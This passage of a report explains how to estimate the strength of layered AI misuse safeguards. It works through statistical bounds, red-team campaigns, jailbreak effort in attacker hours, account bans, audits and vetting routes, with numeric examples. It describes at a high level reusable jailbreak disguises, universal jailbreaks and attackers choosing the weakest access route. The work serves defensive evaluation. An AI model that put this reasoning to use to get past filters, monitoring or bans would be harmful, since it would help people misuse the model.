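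The product rule takes far fewer trials than testing the whole stack, but it assumes that the layers fail independently. If a company runs 300 trials on each of two layers with no misses, it could conclude that each layer misses less than 1% of attacks and multiply to get less than 1 in 10,000 for the stack. Showing this directly would take over 29,000 more trials. However, 300 trials are far too few to test whether the layers fail independently at such low miss rates.

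A measured failure rate also depends on what counts as one trial. Kaur discusses Anthropic's report that an early model, Claude 2, gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but reported the number of prompts with a failure, not the number of failed responses, so the figure doesn't give the chance that a user would receive a harmful response.

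The 3/n bound doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts, because it describes attacks drawn at random from the same mixture as the test. Suppose one disguise beats every layer and makes up 1 in 100,000 attacks in that mixture. A test of 30,000 attacks has a 74% chance of not including it. The company could correctly report a rate below 1 in 10,000 for the mixture, while an attacker who has found the disguise succeeds every time.

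Adaptive testing doesn't produce thousands of independent trials either, because each try builds on the last. Kaur counts a tester's whole campaign as one trial. If all ten of the company's testers had failed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would have been about 26% per campaign, no matter how many prompts they had sent. That figure would apply only to attackers with similar skill, time and information.

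Testers' failure to break a stack can be strong evidence that it is safe if they would probably have broken a weak one. In one of Kaur's examples, testers succeed against an unsafe system 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single failed attempt by the testers then shifts the odds by a factor of nine towards the acceptable system. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to give as much evidence that a harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. To measure the 90% success rate, a company has to give its testers a system with a known weakness, such as a copy of the stack with one layer secretly switched off. Kaur writes that laboratories often build suitable reference models but almost never report how often testers succeed against them.

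### From testers' hours to risk

Attacker effort is one of the few measures of safeguard strength that governments have published. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

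Whether several hours is enough depends on what the attacker is trying to do. Clymer and colleagues connect effort to risk in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their hypothetical developer plots the number of harmful requests each tester has completed against the hours spent. Plotting a separate curve for each tester distinguishes those who struggle for every answer from those who find a reusable way to disguise their requests.

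The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A different team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use.

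In the example, the testers spent 10 hours per useful answer, and monitoring would have banned them 80 times, or twice per answer. Getting a replacement account takes 15 hours, so each answer takes 10 + 2 × 15 = 40 hours.

Clymer and colleagues then calculate how much this delay lowers an attacker's chance of success:

chance with safeguards after time t + E = chance without safeguards after time t,

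where E is the extra time needed to get the same answers past the safeguards. Suppose an attacker with an unguarded model would use eight answers in a month. Getting eight answers past the company's safeguards takes another eight weeks, so a month's progress now takes about three months.

The effect on risk depends on how long people are willing to continue. Suppose 100 people a year make a serious attempt, and no attempt succeeds with less progress than two weeks with an unguarded model would provide.

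| Person gives up after | People | Chance of success without AI | With unguarded AI | With safeguards, 40 hours per answer | With safeguards, 10 hours per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| 6 months | 20 | 1% | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 1.85 |

The unguarded model adds 3.1 expected successes a year to the 0.2 that would happen anyway. With safeguards that take attackers 40 hours to get past for each answer, it adds 0.5. The safeguards prevent most of the added harm because many people give up before they get an answer, even though every determined tester might eventually get one.

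Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. They recommend erring on the side of caution, but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies. One doubtful assumption is that attackers can use only a limited number of answers a day. An attacker with a reusable disguise might collect all 40 answers in one afternoon and save them. The approach also works poorly for harms that need only a few requests, since delay then matters much less.

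### Bans and repairs

A layer that limits the number of tries can make attacks much harder, even if it never blocks a request. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that repeating attacks on AI agents raised the average success rate from 57% to 80% in the tests behind NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) proposes predicting how many answers a model can give to a prompt before one is unsafe, and using that prediction to set usage limits.

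For the company's public app, the cost of an answer is

hours per answer = (hours per try + chance of a ban × hours to replace an account) ÷ chance of success.

Each try takes 2 hours, leads to a ban 40% of the time and succeeds 20% of the time. Each ban adds 15 hours, so an answer takes an average of (2 + 0.4 × 15) ÷ 0.2 = 40 hours.

| Version of the public app | Hours per answer |
|---|---|
| Current | 40 |
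| No bans | 10 |
| Replacing an account takes 30 hours | 70 |
| Better filters halve the chance of success | 80 |

Without bans, the model would add 1.65 expected successes a year instead of 0.5. Doubling the time it takes to replace an account helps almost as much as halving the success rate, and may be easier. But for criminals who can buy stolen accounts cheaply, the time required would be close to 10 hours.

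Fixing jailbreaks limits how long an attacker can reuse them. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example updates its models every 24 hours using jailbreaks it finds through its output filter, on the internet or through a reward programme. It needs several sources because an attack could get past every filter undetected.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that made all the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, risk took three months to rise above the acceptable limit, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act in time. One month is far too long if the harm takes only a few days, a case they leave to future work.

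### Audits

An audit affects the estimate by limiting how long another layer can be broken without anybody noticing, so multiplying its miss rate by those of the filters would be a mistake.

Suppose engineers accidentally disable the output filter once a year on average, and an auditor checks it every three months. Each failure will last about six weeks on average before the auditor finds it, so the filter will be off about one eighth of the time. While it is off, 10% of the saved attacks get through the public app instead of 3%. The average success rate over the year is 0.875 × 3% + 0.125 × 10% = 3.9%. Monthly checks would lower this to 3.3%, and an automatic test attack every day would bring it very close to 3%. An attacker who discovers the gap can concentrate on it, so the length of the longest failure matters as well as the average success rate. Such failures can last many months, as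 Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its filters on contractor traffic did.

Auditors also need to check that the company is running the layers it tested. Yang requested a particular AI judge, but the service supplied a different version in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was the field recording which model answered each call. A company that didn't keep this record would have attributed one model's miss rate to another.

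The AI Security Institute recommends that outside organisations either gather evidence about safeguards or assess the developer's evidence, and that developers repeat their assessments as new jailbreaks appear. It uses the term "maintenance safeguards" for measures that keep other safeguards effective, and lists them separately from safeguards that block requests or restrict access.

### Reporting a range

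Next year's attacks may have more or less overlap than the company's saved attacks. The company can show how much this matters by changing only the overlap and keeping each layer's miss rate the same.

| Route | Independent misses | Measured on saved attacks | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | 0.6% | 3% | 10% |
| Business customers | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| Approved researchers, after vetting | 30% | 30% | 30% |

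If a company has no joint measurements, it can choose an intermediate value. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed set of safeguards for government chatbots, does this with the formula

joint miss rate = (product of the miss rates)¹⁻ᵏ × (miss rate of the worst layer)ᵏ,

where k runs from 0 for independent layers to 1 for complete overlap. If the worst layer is the one that misses the most attacks, the formula gives 30% for the public app when k is 1. That is too high, because the output filter would still stop 90% of the attacks. Using the best layer's miss rate instead gives the correct limit of 10%, and a value of 2.4% when k is 0.5. The result still depends on somebody's choice of k, so it is a way to explore assumptions and not a substitute for testing.

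The high end of the range matters because a single event can defeat several layers. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien et al., 2023) describes an American bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. The break-up and fall defeated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented a detonation.

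The company should report its adaptive tests separately, because the testers' 20% success rate lies outside the range for the saved attacks. It can also give a range for attacker effort. The average tester needed 40 hours per answer, including time lost to bans. The best tester got 15 answers in 40 hours but would have lost seven accounts. At 15 hours per lost account, that is (40 + 7 × 15) ÷ 15, or about 10 hours per answer. The model would then add between 0.5 and 1.65 expected successes a year, depending on whether real attackers are more like the average tester or the best one.

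Those figures hold only if attackers use the public app. Suppose an impostor needs 100 hours to get past the vetting for researchers, and monitoring bans the account after only 2% of tries because unusual questions are normal there. If each try has a 30% chance of success, each answer takes (2 + 0.02 × 100) ÷ 0.3, or about 13 hours. All 40 answers would take about 630 hours, including the first vetting, compared with 1,600 hours for the average tester on the public app. The researcher route would then be the fastest for most attackers. The company has measured its filters carefully, but its overall estimate depends mainly on the vetting, which it has not yet tested.
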